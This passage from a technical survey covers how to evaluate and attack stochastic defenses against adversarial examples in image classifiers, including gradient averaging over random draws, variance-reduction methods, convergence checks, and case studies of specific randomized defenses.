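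Their experiments mostly agree with the theory. Raising the number of prediction draws from 1 to 100 changed robust accuracy by less than one point for five of six networks. The sixth network's robust accuracy rose from 44.7% to 48.0%, but its clean accuracy also rose, from 79.2% to 85.7%. The theory covers only the average reduction in the lead, so the number of images that cross the decision boundary can still depend on n, as it did when Du and colleagues rescored their saved images.

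Using more attack draws lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 48.0% with one draw to 45.0% with five and 43.9% with ten, while the average cosine rose from 0.20 to 0.26 and 0.27. Attacks of 100 PGD steps also grew stronger with more draws per step, but the number of steps in those tests was fixed, so the attacks with more draws also computed more gradients.

Däubener and Fischer conclude that an attacker can never fully overcome the randomness, because the angle stays above zero even with unlimited attack draws. That is true if the comparison is with an attacker who knows the prediction draws in advance. But by their calculation, a step based on unlimited attack draws reduces the lead, on average, as much as it would against the fully averaged classifier. The remaining angle therefore doesn't make the randomized version safer than that classifier on average.

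### Choosing the number of draws and steps

A sensible first step is to measure s² directly. The attacker computes two independent averages of m gradients at the same image and finds the cosine c between them. Under the approximation above, $c \approx 1/(1+s^2/m)$, so

$$s^2 \approx m\left(\frac{1}{c}-1\right).$$

If two averages of ten draws have a cosine of 0.2, s² is about 40. An average of 40 draws would then have a cosine of about 0.71 with the mean gradient. The measurement is worth repeating on partly attacked images, because the mean gradient can shrink during an attack while the noise stays the same. This is also a good reason to use few draws early and more later, as the published attack on k-winners-take-all did.

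If s² is well below 1, the draws nearly agree, and the attacker can use one draw per step and put the rest of the budget into more steps. If s² is large, it makes sense to try several splits of the same budget on a small set of images, such as 1,000 steps × 1 draw, 200 × 5, 100 × 10 and 50 × 20. Each split needs its own step size, because a size tuned for ten draws puts single draws at a disadvantage. Each split also needs enough steps to cross the allowed range and follow the gradient as it changes.

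The results of Sitawarin and colleagues suggest adding steps before adding draws per step. With ten draws per step, each doubling of the steps in their margin attack lowered robust accuracy by about 7 points between 50 and 200 steps, and by about 4 points between 200 and 800. Doubling the draws from 10 to 20 at 200 steps also lowered it by about 4 points, so by then doubling either one had about the same effect. Even their strongest attack needed more than 1,000 steps before its results began to level off.

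The best split between draws and steps also depends on hardware. If a batch of images already fills the graphics processor, m draws take about m times as long as one. If the processor has room for m copies of each image, it can compute all the draws in one batch, so extra draws may add little time. Filling the spare memory with draws is then a reasonable default, even if taking more steps would in theory be a better use of a fixed number of gradients.

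### Why more draws don't cure a biased gradient

All of this assumes that the single-draw gradient is right on average. If it has bias b and variance σ², the mean squared error of an average over m draws is

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{m}.$$

More draws reduce only the second term. With signed steps, they can make the attack worse. Suppose a pixel's true gradient is positive, but the estimate has a mean of −σ/10. The estimate then has the wrong sign 54% of the time with one draw, 84% with 100 draws, and 98% with 400.

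A biased gradient can still be the better choice when the attack averages only a few draws. If it has bias $b$ and per-draw variance $v_b$, and an unbiased alternative has a larger per-draw variance $v_u$, the biased gradient has the smaller expected squared error as long as the number of draws $m$ is less than $(v_u - v_b)/b^2$. It may therefore be more accurate than the alternative with 10 draws but less accurate with 1,000.

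If robust accuracy stops falling as m grows, the attacker may have removed most of the noise or may be following a biased gradient. Close agreement between draws doesn't rule out bias, since every draw in the random threshold example gives a gradient of zero although the true slope is 1. A better check is to move the image slightly in several directions and compare the change in average loss with the change the gradient predicts. The comparison should use the same draws before and after each move, and enough of them to catch any jumps.

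## Attacks that reduce gradient variance

Averaging more draws makes a gradient less noisy but takes a lot of compute. An attacker can also make each draw less noisy, reuse gradients from earlier steps or choose the draws more carefully. Sitawarin and colleagues attacked their own random transformation defense by making each draw less noisy and reusing earlier gradients. On Imagenette, the ten-class subset of ImageNet, classic EOT lowered the defense's accuracy from 89.04% to 70.79%, and their new attack lowered it to 6.34%.

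An automated search tuned 33 types of transformation to make the defense as strong as possible. The final version kept 18 and applied up to 14 of them to each copy of an image.

### How the attack works

The attack starts from a random point within the perturbation budget. At each step, it averages the logits over ten random draws of the defense and computes the margin loss on that average. Because this loss has no softmax, a few draws cannot receive nearly all the weight, so the gradients vary less.

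The second change shrinks part of the gradient as it passes back through the network. The classifier is a ResNet, whose blocks each output $h + r(h)$, where $h$ is the block's input and $r$ is a learned function. The derivative of a block is $1 + r'(h)$, where the 1 comes from the skip connection, which carries $h$ forward unchanged. The attack multiplies $r'(h)$ by 0.5, so any part of the gradient that passes through ten learned functions shrinks to about a thousandth of its size, and the part that passes only through skip connections is unchanged. This biases the gradient, but Sitawarin and colleagues accept the bias because they treat the attack as a transfer problem, in which a perturbation computed on some draws has to work on others. Earlier research had found that gradients through skip connections transfer better between networks.

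The attack then replaces the gradient with its sign, so that one unusually large gradient can't dominate later steps. Finally, it averages over time with AggMo (aggregated momentum), an optimizer that keeps B running sums, called velocities, each with its own damping constant $\mu_b$:

$$v_b \leftarrow \mu_b v_b + \mathrm{sign}(\hat G), \qquad x \leftarrow x + \frac{\alpha}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} v_b.$$

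Here $\hat G$ is the gradient from the current step's draws. The velocity gives full weight to the latest sign, weight $\mu$ to the one before, $\mu^2$ to the one before that, and so on. If the noise is independent between steps and the mean stays constant, the velocity is as precise as a plain average over $(1+\mu)/(1-\mu)$ steps, which is 19 steps for $\mu = 0.9$ and 199 for $\mu = 0.99$. However, the older gradients were computed on an image that has since changed. The weighted average age of the gradients is $\mu/(1-\mu)$ steps, or 9 and 99 for these two values of $\mu$.

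Momentum also recovers some of the information that the signs discard. With μ = 0.99, a pixel whose gradient always has the same sign builds up a velocity of 100, while one whose sign is random typically reaches about 7. The attack therefore moves pixels farther when their gradients are consistent.

Ordinary momentum also worked, but the best damping constant changed with the dataset and the transformations. AggMo was less sensitive to these changes because it averages velocities with different damping constants. Sitawarin and colleagues used six velocities and found that four or more gave about the same result.

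### What each change contributed

When Sitawarin and colleagues kept AggMo but removed the margin loss and the skip-connection weighting, accuracy fell to 23%, but much more slowly than with all three. When they kept the loss and the weighting but used no momentum, accuracy fell only to 51%.

These figures leave out the effect of the shared transformation order, which every attack except classic EOT used. Sharing the order alone took classic EOT from 70.79% to 51.44%. It therefore accounts for about 19 of the 64 points between classic EOT and the full attack, while momentum accounts for another 28 and the loss and weighting for the last 17. Adding the changes in a different sequence would change these shares. The runs may also have differed in length.

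The skip-connection weighting helped at equal numbers of steps, lowering accuracy from 58.3% to 51.7% after 800 steps without momentum. Three other techniques borrowed from transfer attacks weakened the margin attack at 800 steps. One was an earlier form of momentum, which helped at 50 steps but left accuracy 7 points higher at 800, so adding momentum isn't enough if its settings are poor.

The new attack improved on classic EOT much less on CIFAR-10 than on Imagenette. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 81.12% without an attack, 33.83% under classic EOT and 29.91% under the new attack. Sitawarin and colleagues don't explain the difference between the datasets. Gradients on CIFAR-10 may already have agreed fairly well between draws, leaving little noise to remove.

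They also tried AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks designed for deterministic networks. Even with ten draws per gradient, it left accuracy at 85.46% on Imagenette and 61.13% on CIFAR-10, making it a much weaker attack than classic EOT. Its attacks usually stop at the first wrong label, which may come from one lucky draw. AutoAttack's own mode for randomized defenses, which averages 20 draws, had almost no effect on Imagenette, leaving accuracy at 88.62%.

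### Whether lower variance makes an attack stronger

Sitawarin and colleagues measured the variance of single-draw signed gradients under several losses and transfer techniques. Classic EOT had the highest variance and was the weakest of the losses. The margin loss with skip-connection weighting had the lowest variance and was the strongest. They call attack strength "strongly correlated" with variance and advise attackers to reduce variance, use accelerated optimizers and run many steps.

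The correlation is based on only a handful of attacks, which differ in more than variance. A new loss changes the direction of the average gradient as well as how much individual gradients vary around it. Momentum, which contributed more than the loss, isn't in the comparison because it leaves the individual gradients unchanged. The shared order also helped far more than the small drop in measured variance can explain.

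A better test keeps the objective fixed and changes only the number of draws. *DRIFT* did this for its own stochastic defense with 5, 10 and 20 draws per step. Accuracy fell with each increase in draws at every perturbation budget. Going from 5 to 20 draws lowered it by 5.8 points at a budget of 1 brightness level and by about 19 points at 4 to 8 levels. This shows that less noise made the attack stronger, but not that averaging was the best use of the extra gradients, since the 20-draw attack computed four times as many.

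In Sitawarin and colleagues' experiments, more draws strengthened their margin attack, with or without the skip-connection weighting, but did not strengthen classic EOT. This is probably because lower variance strengthens an attack only if the average gradient points in a useful direction.

### Momentum with averaged gradients

Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues (2022), in *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, combined momentum with EOT more simply. Their attack, MIME (Momentum Iterative Method over Expectation), keeps one velocity:

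$$g^{(j)} = \gamma\, g^{(j-1)} + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \frac{\partial L}{\partial t_i(x^{(j)})}.$$

The experiments used MIME with γ = 0.5, ten steps and ten draws per step. At this γ, momentum reduces variance only as much as a plain average over three steps. MIME takes the derivative with respect to the transformed image, which amounts to treating each transformation as the identity. It can therefore attack the original BaRT defense, including the transformations that have no useful derivative.

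On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031, MIME reduced BaRT's accuracy from 98.4% to 3.4% when the defense applied one transformation, from 95.3% to 15.0% with five, and from 92.5% to 43.5% with ten. Rathbun and colleagues also attacked two versions of Trash is Treasure, a defense that runs an adversarial attack against one network and has another network classify the resulting image. Accuracy fell from 90.1% to 8.6% for one version and from 76.6% to 26.2% for the other.

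MIME beat both the momentum attack without averaging and APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. But MIME computed 100 gradients per image, compared with 10 and 20 for the others, so the comparison doesn't show how much combining momentum with averaging helped. The 43.5% for ten transformations probably makes the defense look stronger than it is, because the step size was a tenth of the budget and, with signed steps, a pixel could reach its limit only if all ten steps moved it in the same direction.

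The combination was still in use in 2026. *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (2026) describes an attack that applies random geometric transformations, accumulates momentum, steps along the sign of the velocity and gradually reduces the step size.

### Choosing the draws more carefully

Statisticians have other ways to get a more precise average from the same number of random samples. Four of them could help an EOT attack:

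- **Common random numbers** cancel much of the noise in a comparison of two images or two attacks, as they do in finite differences.
- **Stratified draws** divide the range of a random quantity into equal parts and sample once from each, so that the draws can't all land in one region by chance.
- **Antithetic pairs** match each draw with its opposite, such as a rotation to the left with an equal rotation to the right.
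- **Control variates** subtract a quantity that varies with the gradient and has a known average, then add that average back.

Suppose a defense rotates the image by an angle θ, spread evenly from −1 to 1 as a fraction of the largest rotation, and that one pixel's gradient is $g(\theta) = \theta^2 + 2\theta$. Its mean is 1/3, so the attacker should raise the pixel. A single draw gives the wrong sign half the time. With two draws, the methods compare as follows:

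| Two draws | Variance of the average | Wrong sign |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.71 | 39% |
| Stratified, one from each half of the range | 0.21 | 29% |
| Antithetic, θ and −θ | 0.09 | Never |
| Independent, with 2θ as a control variate | 0.04 | Never |

In the antithetic pair, the +2θ and −2θ terms cancel, leaving θ². The control variate subtracts 2θ from every draw, which doesn't bias the estimate because 2θ averages to zero. It would take 16 independent draws to match the variance of the antithetic pair and 32 to match that of the control variate.

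These gains depend on how the gradient varies with the random parameter. If two paired gradients each have variance σ² and their correlation is ρ, their average has variance $\sigma^2(1+\rho)/2$. In the example, ρ is −0.875. If the gradient were θ² alone, both rotations would give the same value, ρ would be 1, and the second draw would not reduce the variance. A real defense also has many random parameters, and some, such as the order of the transformations, have no natural opposite. With ten draws, an attacker can stratify each parameter separately but can't cover all their combinations.

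A control variate for an attack could use the gradient at an earlier image $x_0$. The attacker first computes an accurate average $G_0$ there using many draws, and then at each later image x uses

$$G_0 + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \left[\nabla \ell(x,t_i) - \nabla \ell(x_0,t_i)\right].$$

If gradients at the two images have equal variance σ² and correlation ρ on the same draw, this estimate has variance $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)/m$, not counting the error in $G_0$. It needs two gradients per draw, so it has lower variance than ordinary averaging with the same number of gradients only if ρ is above 0.75. It should therefore work best when the image has moved very little.

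### What has been tested on defenses

Of these four tools, only common random numbers have clearly been used on a stochastic defense's own draws, and their benefit hasn't been measured. Salman and colleagues reused the same noise at every step of their attack on randomized smoothing. They said this helps stabilize the attack, but didn't compare it with using fresh noise. Reusing only a few draws risks overfitting the perturbation to them. *DRIFT* shared random numbers between the runs it compared, which makes the differences more precise but doesn't strengthen the attack. Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, used the same fixed noise for the attack and for scoring. This removes the randomness from the defense, so the scores are for a different system.

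Attackers have tried antithetic pairs of queries against a stochastic defense, but have not paired the defense's random draws. *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation* (2021) analyzes an attacker who queries a service at pairs of images, one on either side of the current image. The service adds separate noise to each answer, so pairing doesn't cancel it. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 made the estimated direction nearly random. *Query-Efficient Adversarial Attack Based on Latin Hypercube Sampling* (2022) similarly stratifies the attacker's search directions.

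The clearest recent measurement comes from robot training. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) reports that stratified sampling halved one component of the gradient variance with no extra overhead, and that antithetic noise removed another 17%. The training method adds noise to the robot's actions and trains a model to remove it. This is similar enough to diffusion purification that both techniques are worth trying in attacks on it, but the result is not direct evidence about robust accuracy.

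The closest test of control variates is *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability* (2021), which corrects the gradient of one randomly chosen network using the average gradient of a group of networks. It aimed to fool other networks, not a stochastic defense. According to the textbook chapter *Variance Reduction Techniques*, the largest gains come from exploiting specific features of a problem, so an attacker should first find out which random choices cause most of the variation between gradients.

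### Why adversarial training stalled

Sitawarin and colleagues also tried to strengthen their defense with adversarial training, using the new attack to generate the training images. Ten steps of PGD usually produce attacks strong enough to train an ordinary network. Even the new attack needed more than 1,000 steps against the random transformations before its results began to level off, but the team had enough compute for only 50 steps during training.

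| Defense | Imagenette, under attack | CIFAR-10, under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Random transformations | 6.34% | 29.91% |
| Random transformations with adversarial training | 8.68% | 41.30% |
| Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, no randomness | 37.10% | 45.30% |

Adversarial training barely helped on Imagenette. Sitawarin and colleagues think the 50-step attack was too weak, so the network trained on images that were hardly adversarial. Without momentum, 50 steps of the attack had left accuracy at about 80%. Training helped much more on CIFAR-10, where classic EOT was already nearly as strong as the new attack, but the result still fell short of ordinary adversarial training.

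Training against an attack with 1,000 steps and ten draws per step would take 10,000 gradients each time an image was used, compared with 10 for an ordinary network. Sitawarin and colleagues considered this too much computation to try, so they couldn't confirm that a stronger attack would have solved the problem.

Randomness doesn't always make adversarial training this difficult. Salman and colleagues trained networks for randomized smoothing with attacks of at most 10 steps and 8 draws per step. On CIFAR-10, the share of images with a guaranteed correct label at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 rose from 43% to 58%. On ImageNet, they used a single draw and one or two steps, and still improved on earlier guarantees. Their defense only adds Gaussian noise, while the defense Sitawarin and colleagues studied can flip, blur, recolor and compress the same image, which may be why its gradients are much harder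 to average.

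## Checking that an attack has converged

A defense's accuracy under one attack is only an upper bound on its robust accuracy, because a better attack may lower it. Evaluators therefore need checks that distinguish a strong defense from a weak attack. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) listed many of these checks in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, but warned that completing the list is neither necessary nor sufficient for a sound evaluation.

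### More steps and more draws

The simplest check is to double the number of steps k and see whether the attack fools the classifier on more images. Carlini and colleagues report that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, with a budget of 8 brightness levels, usually converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, though some defenses have required a million. They also argue that almost any realistic attacker who can compute 100 steps can compute 1,000.

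For a stochastic defense, the number of draws per step, m, needs a separate test with the number of steps, k, held fixed. This is because too few draws can make most steps cancel each other out, while too few steps can end the attack before it converges, even with an accurate gradient. Each setting still needs its own step size.

If scaling up an attack doesn't make it stronger, a different attack may still break the defense. When Sitawarin and colleagues raised the number of draws from 5 to 20, classic EOT got no stronger against their defense, but their tuned attack broke it.

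In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) turned several checks into automatic alarms. One alarm tracks the best loss so far and goes off if the last ten steps produced at least 1% of the total improvement. This alarm is unreliable against a stochastic defense, because the best loss may come from a lucky draw. If the noise is much larger than the attack's progress, the best of 100 losses falls within the last ten steps only about 10% of the time, so the alarm would stay silent in about 90% of runs even if the attack was still slowly improving. Measuring the loss on the same held-out draws every few steps removes much of this noise.

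### Draws the attack has not used

If the loss rises on the attack's own draws but not on fresh ones, the attack has overfitted, as PGD did with five fixed zoom levels. Fresh draws also matter when an attack chooses which image to keep. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in four popular libraries returned the last image of a run, even if an earlier image had fooled the classifier. Returning the best image fixes this for a deterministic classifier, but with a stochastic one, an image may score best by chance, so the evaluator has to score it again on fresh draws.

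Comparing the average gradients of two independent batches of draws shows how much noise remains. Besides their cosine, the evaluator can measure the share of pixels whose signs match, which is more relevant to signed steps. If each sign is wrong with probability q, the expected share of matches is

$$a = 1 - 2q(1-q), \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = \frac{1-\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}.$$

A match rate of 73% implies that about 16% of signs are wrong, while 50% means the signs are pure noise. This is a rough guide because error rates vary between pixels.

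The two batches must not share draws. Sitawarin and colleagues instead compared each draw's gradient with the mean gradient over all draws, including that one. If the gradients were pure noise, this comparison would give a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.32, with ten draws, while independent batches would give about zero.

### Fixed randomness and larger budgets

Carlini and colleagues recommend attacking the defense with its randomness fixed to one draw and scoring the attack on that same draw. Once this attack succeeds, the evaluator can restore the randomness gradually and watch the success rate fall. If the attack fails on the fixed draw, sampling noise can't be the cause. The gradient may be faulty, or the network may be robust without the randomness, since Lucas and colleagues found that randomness is often unnecessary for a defense's robustness.

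Fixing the draw also helps interpret another of Pintor and colleagues' alarms. This alarm compares the loss at an image with the loss at 100 points within a distance of 0.001, and goes off if the average change is at least 10%. In a stochastic defense, either a jagged loss or a change of draw can trigger it. If it still goes off when the draw is fixed, the loss itself is jagged.

Another test is to run the attack with a large budget. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same solid gray. The defense then produces the same distribution of labels for every image, so its expected accuracy on ten equally common classes is 10%. If an attack with that budget leaves accuracy above 10%, it has missed perturbations known to exist. Reaching zero accuracy is weaker evidence that the attack has converged, because an attack can succeed with huge perturbations and still miss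 small ones.

Pintor and colleagues used several of these checks to fix an attack on a defense that randomly transforms images. They averaged gradients, kept the best adversarial image found and ran more steps, which together reduced the model's accuracy on 100 images from 32% to 0%. APGD without averaging had left accuracy at 12%. They caution that a stronger attack may still exist even when the checks find no problems.

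### Attacks that avoid the defense's gradient

A white-box attack has more information than a gradient-free attack, which uses only the model's outputs, or a transfer attack, which computes its images on another network. It should therefore do better than either. Carlini and colleagues advise comparing the attacks image by image, because two attacks can have the same average success rate even when only the weaker one succeeds on some images. For a transfer attack, they suggest using a substitute network as similar as possible to the defended one.

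If one of these attacks does better than the white-box attack, the white-box attack needs work. If a gradient-free attack does worse, that is weak evidence about a stochastic defense, because random outputs hamper gradient-free attacks too. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) tested Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that improve its objective. Even with 20 outputs averaged per comparison, Square Attack left a randomized ensemble with 78.61% accuracy, while APGD reduced it to 48.81%.

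### A plateau caused by a biased gradient

Suppose two pixels $x_1$ and $x_2$ start at 0, and the attacker can raise each to 0.3. On each draw, the correct label leads by $2 + u - 5x_1$, where $u$ is uniform between −1 and 1. The lead drops by a further 3 if $x_2$ exceeds a random threshold, uniform between 0 and 1. Raising $x_2$ therefore makes errors more likely, but the lead's gradient with respect to $x_2$ is zero on almost every draw.

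PGD started from the original image raises pixel $x_1$ to 0.3 and never changes pixel $x_2$. The defense still classifies the resulting image correctly on 75% of draws. Raising both pixels would reduce this to 52.5%.

| Check | Result | Does it reveal the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| More steps or more draws | Accuracy stays at 75% | No |
| Fresh draws | Accuracy is still 75% | No |
| Two independent batches | The gradients are identical | No |
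| Budget raised to 1 | Accuracy falls to 0% | No |
| One fixed draw | The attack fails on 75% of draws | Possibly, but a robust network could give the same result |
| Random search with many draws per image | Accuracy falls toward 52.5% | Yes |

The same thing can happen on real images. When Sitawarin and colleagues attacked BaRT, BPDA gradients were far less effective than exact gradients, and averaging over more draws would not have corrected the direction of the BPDA gradients.

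### Planting an adversarial example

An evaluator can also test an attack on a network that is known to have an adversarial example. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) build such a network for each test image. They sample some perturbed copies of the image from well inside the perturbation budget and others from its edge. They then keep every layer of the defended network except the last, and train a new last layer to separate the two groups perfectly. This makes every sampled point at the edge an adversarial example.

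They run the original attack on this modified network and require it to succeed on at least 95% of images. They also try random search with about as many queries, because passing a test that random search can also pass is weak evidence that the attack works well.

The original attacks on 11 of 13 published defenses failed the test. One of these attacks found an adversarial example for only 4% of images, because its code let the network's normalization statistics change during the attack. Fixing this and increasing the steps from 20 to 75 raised the success rate to 100%. The repaired attack also cut the real defense's accuracy from 60.15% to 1% or less.

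Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack moved images away from the network's predicted label instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected an existing mistake. The modified network makes no mistakes on the original images, so the test couldn't reveal this bug. In the other, the test was too easy, and random search succeeded on more than 75% of images.

A stochastic defense complicates the test because the features of a single image vary between draws. The evaluator could train the new layer on many draws of each point, then confirm that the planted example works on fresh draws. Otherwise, an attack might fail only because the planted example is unreliable.

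### AutoAttack's mode for random models

Croce and Hein adapted AutoAttack to stochastic defenses by averaging 20 gradients at each step. They dropped FAB, an attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation, because its images lie so close to the decision boundary that a new draw of the defense's randomness can restore the correct label. The "random" mode that later evaluations use contains two versions of APGD, one with cross-entropy loss and one with a loss based on differences between logits.

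In all nine of Croce and Hein's tests on randomized defenses, robust accuracy fell below the published figure, by 5.9 to 37.7 points. But six of the tests used energy-based classifiers whose randomness had little effect, and they attacked these without averaging. Only the other three tests, with drops of 5.9, 22.6 and 26.5 points, are evidence about averaging over 20 draws.

AutoAttack's random mode had almost no effect on the defense of Sitawarin and colleagues, and even its standard mode left accuracy at 85.46%, compared with 6.34% under their tuned attack. They attribute this partly to AutoAttack stopping at the first wrong label. Suppose each step raises an image's chance of error by one percentage point, and the attack checks one random draw per step. More than half of such attacks would stop by step 12, with an error chance of at most 12%, whereas continuing to step 60 would have raised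 it to 60%.

However, early stopping can't explain most of the failure. Sitawarin and colleagues also counted an image as broken if AutoAttack recorded a single error on it. By that count, accuracy was still 83.83% in random mode and 77.34% in standard mode. The attacks never found an error on the images that remained unbroken, so they never stopped early on them.

APGD's rules for adjusting its step size may be another cause. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, then returns to the best image found so far. When the noise is much larger than the progress made at each step, the measured loss rises on only about half the steps, so the step size shrinks too soon. The "best" image may also have a high measured loss by chance. Finally, AutoAttack uses 100 steps by default, far fewer than the 1,000 or more that Sitawarin and colleagues' own attack needed.

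### A defense built from oscillators

In September 2026, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues reported high robustness from a network of coupled oscillators, whose units rotate and influence their neighbors, in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*. The oscillators start in random states, which makes the classifier stochastic. It was trained without adversarial examples. Habibi and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8 brightness levels.

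| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 86.81% |
| Square Attack | 81.81% |
| AutoAttack, random mode, 20 draws | 76.63% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 5 draws, 5 restarts | 76.10% |
| Transfer from an ordinary ResNet-50 | 70.59% |

The diagnostics do show that the attack code works on some networks. AutoAttack's random mode reduced accuracy to 0.31% on an ordinary ResNet-50 and to 0.03% on a version of the defense with four-dimensional oscillators instead of two-dimensional ones. So at least some oscillator networks provide useful gradients. Going from 50 to 100 PGD steps lowered accuracy only from 76.51% to 76.10%, so PGD was also close to a plateau.

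Habibi and colleagues consider this steady decline consistent with informative gradients. But a biased attack can also improve before it levels off, as the attack in the two-pixel example does while $x_1$ is rising. They also note that Square Attack did worse than the white-box attacks, as expected if gradients are informative. This is weak evidence because Square Attack did so badly on Croce and Hein's randomized ensemble.

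In the transfer attack, images computed on an ordinary network, without any gradients from the defense, reduced accuracy to about six points below AutoAttack's figure. Both white-box attacks therefore missed adversarial examples within the budget, and 76.63% is too high an estimate of robust accuracy. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may lower it.

Counting an image as broken if either PGD or the transfer attack fooled the network would give an accuracy between about 60% and 70.6%, depending on how many images both attacks broke. Even the top of that range is below the 71.29% that Habibi and colleagues cite for DiffPure, the best earlier stochastic defense in their comparison.

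More draws may not close the gap. A version trained without randomness scored 76.81%, almost the same as the random one, which suggests that sampling noise isn't the main obstacle. This comparison only approximates a test with a fixed draw, because the two networks were trained separately with slightly different settings. Habibi and colleagues also didn't vary the number of draws within one attack or test larger budgets.

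Two of the paper's training runs with the same listed settings produced robust accuracies of 75.85% and 30.13%. A promising next attack is to find images that fool the weaker network and try them on the stronger one. The weaker network is a much closer substitute for the defense than a ResNet-50, so these images may transfer better. If they do, much of the apparent robustness probably comes from gradients that mislead the attack.

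## Defenses that add noise to activations, weights or outputs

Many stochastic defenses leave the image alone and add noise inside the network or to its outputs. Such a network can score well against an attack for three reasons:

- Adversarial training: many designers also train the network on adversarial examples, which would make it more robust without any noise.
- Smoothing: averaging predictions over the noise produces a new function. If its output changes more slowly as the image changes, the robustness is real.
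- Noisy gradients: the attack misses adversarial examples because its gradients differ too much between draws. A better attack removes this apparent robustness.

### Attacking the network without its noise

An evaluator can separate these sources by replacing the noise with its mean and attacking the deterministic network that remains, the mean network. If the noise is Gaussian and centered on zero, this just means switching it off. The evaluator then compares four accuracies at the same perturbation budget:

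| Images computed on | Scored on | What the accuracy shows |
|---|---|---|
| Mean network | Mean network | Robustness without noise, mostly from training |
| Mean network | Noisy defense | An upper bound that doesn't depend on noisy gradients |
| Noisy defense, one draw per step | Noisy defense | The figure designers often report |
| Noisy defense, many draws per step | Noisy defense | Usually the best estimate of robust accuracy |

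If adversarial images computed on the mean network fool the defense more often than those computed on the defense itself, the direct attack has failed, probably because of noisy gradients. If the many-draw attack has converged and the defense is still more robust than the mean network, smoothing is probably why.

The effect of smoothing depends on where the noise enters. Let f be an output of the network as a function of some activations h, and add independent noise η with a small variance σ² to each activation. Then

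$$\mathbb{E}[f(h+\eta)] \approx f(h) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_i \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial h_i^2}.$$

The second term measures curvature. Noise on the logits passes through no further layers, so averaging the logits gives the logits of the mean network. But noise in an early layer passes through many nonlinear layers and can change the averaged prediction.

A network trained with noise may be inaccurate without it, so the evaluator should first check the mean network's accuracy on clean images. If the accuracy is poor, the evaluator can instead attack the network with its random seed fixed, as Carlini and colleagues recommend. Fixing the seed also removes both smoothing and sampling noise, but the result can depend on the seed, so it makes sense to try several.

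### Stochastic activation pruning

Stochastic activation pruning preserves each activation's expected value, so the mean network is the unpruned one. The defense needs no retraining, so its basic version doesn't include adversarial training.

Dhillon and colleagues ran most of the mean-network test themselves. According to Athalye and colleagues, they evaluated the defense only with a single gradient step, but their paper also includes a short iterative attack with steps of one brightness level and 10 draws per step. These are the CIFAR-10 results for a budget of 4 levels, which allows only four steps:

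| Network under test | Images computed on | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | Unpruned network | 89.8% | 31.0% |
| Pruned | Unpruned network | 83.3% | 50.8% |
| Pruned | Pruned network | 83.3% | 76.7% |

Dhillon and colleagues explained that gradients through the pruned network are noisier and take more computation. This is fair, but it means that about 26 points of the 76.7% came from a failed attack. The 20 points between 31.0% and 50.8% could come from smoothing or from images that transferred imperfectly. Smoothing probably contributed little, because Athalye and colleagues' attack reduced accuracy to 9% at a slightly smaller budget, though on a different network.

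Dhillon and colleagues also tried adding Gaussian noise to the weights and activations of the same trained network. None of these versions matched pruning, and the paper left the reason open. A likely reason is the numerical fault that Athalye and colleagues later repaired. Pruning divides by survival probabilities that can be close to zero, which made the gradients explode, while adding Gaussian noise involves no such division. The gradient term that the attack omitted may also have contributed.

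### Random self-ensemble

*Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2017) describes a network with a layer of Gaussian noise before every convolution. On CIFAR-10, with pixel values between 0 and 1, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.2 before the first convolution and 0.1 before the others. The network trains with this noise and predicts by averaging its output probabilities over 50 draws, although about 10 are enough. Training with the noise is essential, because adding it to an ordinary network only at prediction gave an accuracy of about 20% without an attack.

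This defense doesn't use adversarial training, so any real robustness has to come from smoothing or from what the network learns by training with noise. Liu and colleagues showed that, for small noise, such training approximately adds a penalty on the curvature of the loss. They then wrongly equated this penalty with a limit on how fast the loss can change. A steep linear loss has no curvature and so no penalty, yet a small perturbation could raise it a lot.

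Under a Carlini–Wagner attack that accounted for the randomness, the defense kept 86.06% accuracy, compared with 8.93% for an undefended network and 47.93% for the best alternative. Its accuracy fell to 34.75% when the attack gave more weight to fooling the network relative to keeping the perturbation small. The attack has no fixed perturbation budget, so these figures aren't comparable with robust accuracy under PGD.

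Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, attacked the same design with PGD. Averaging 10 draws per step lowered accuracy by about 10% compared with plain PGD, and further draws brought diminishing returns. They concluded that EOT is only partly effective, because the gradients it finds aren't fully useful. But the results would look the same if 10 draws had removed most of the noise and the remaining accuracy were real.

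They also tried adversarial images computed on an ordinary network, but the images didn't transfer to the defended one. The ordinary network had been trained without noise, so it was a poor substitute for the defense. Attacking the defended network with its noise switched off would have been more informative.

### Parametric noise injection

Instead of choosing the noise level by hand, Rakin, He and Fan (2018), in *Parametric Noise Injection*, let the network learn it. In the default version, each weight v in a layer becomes

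$$\tilde v = v + \alpha\,\eta, \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2),$$

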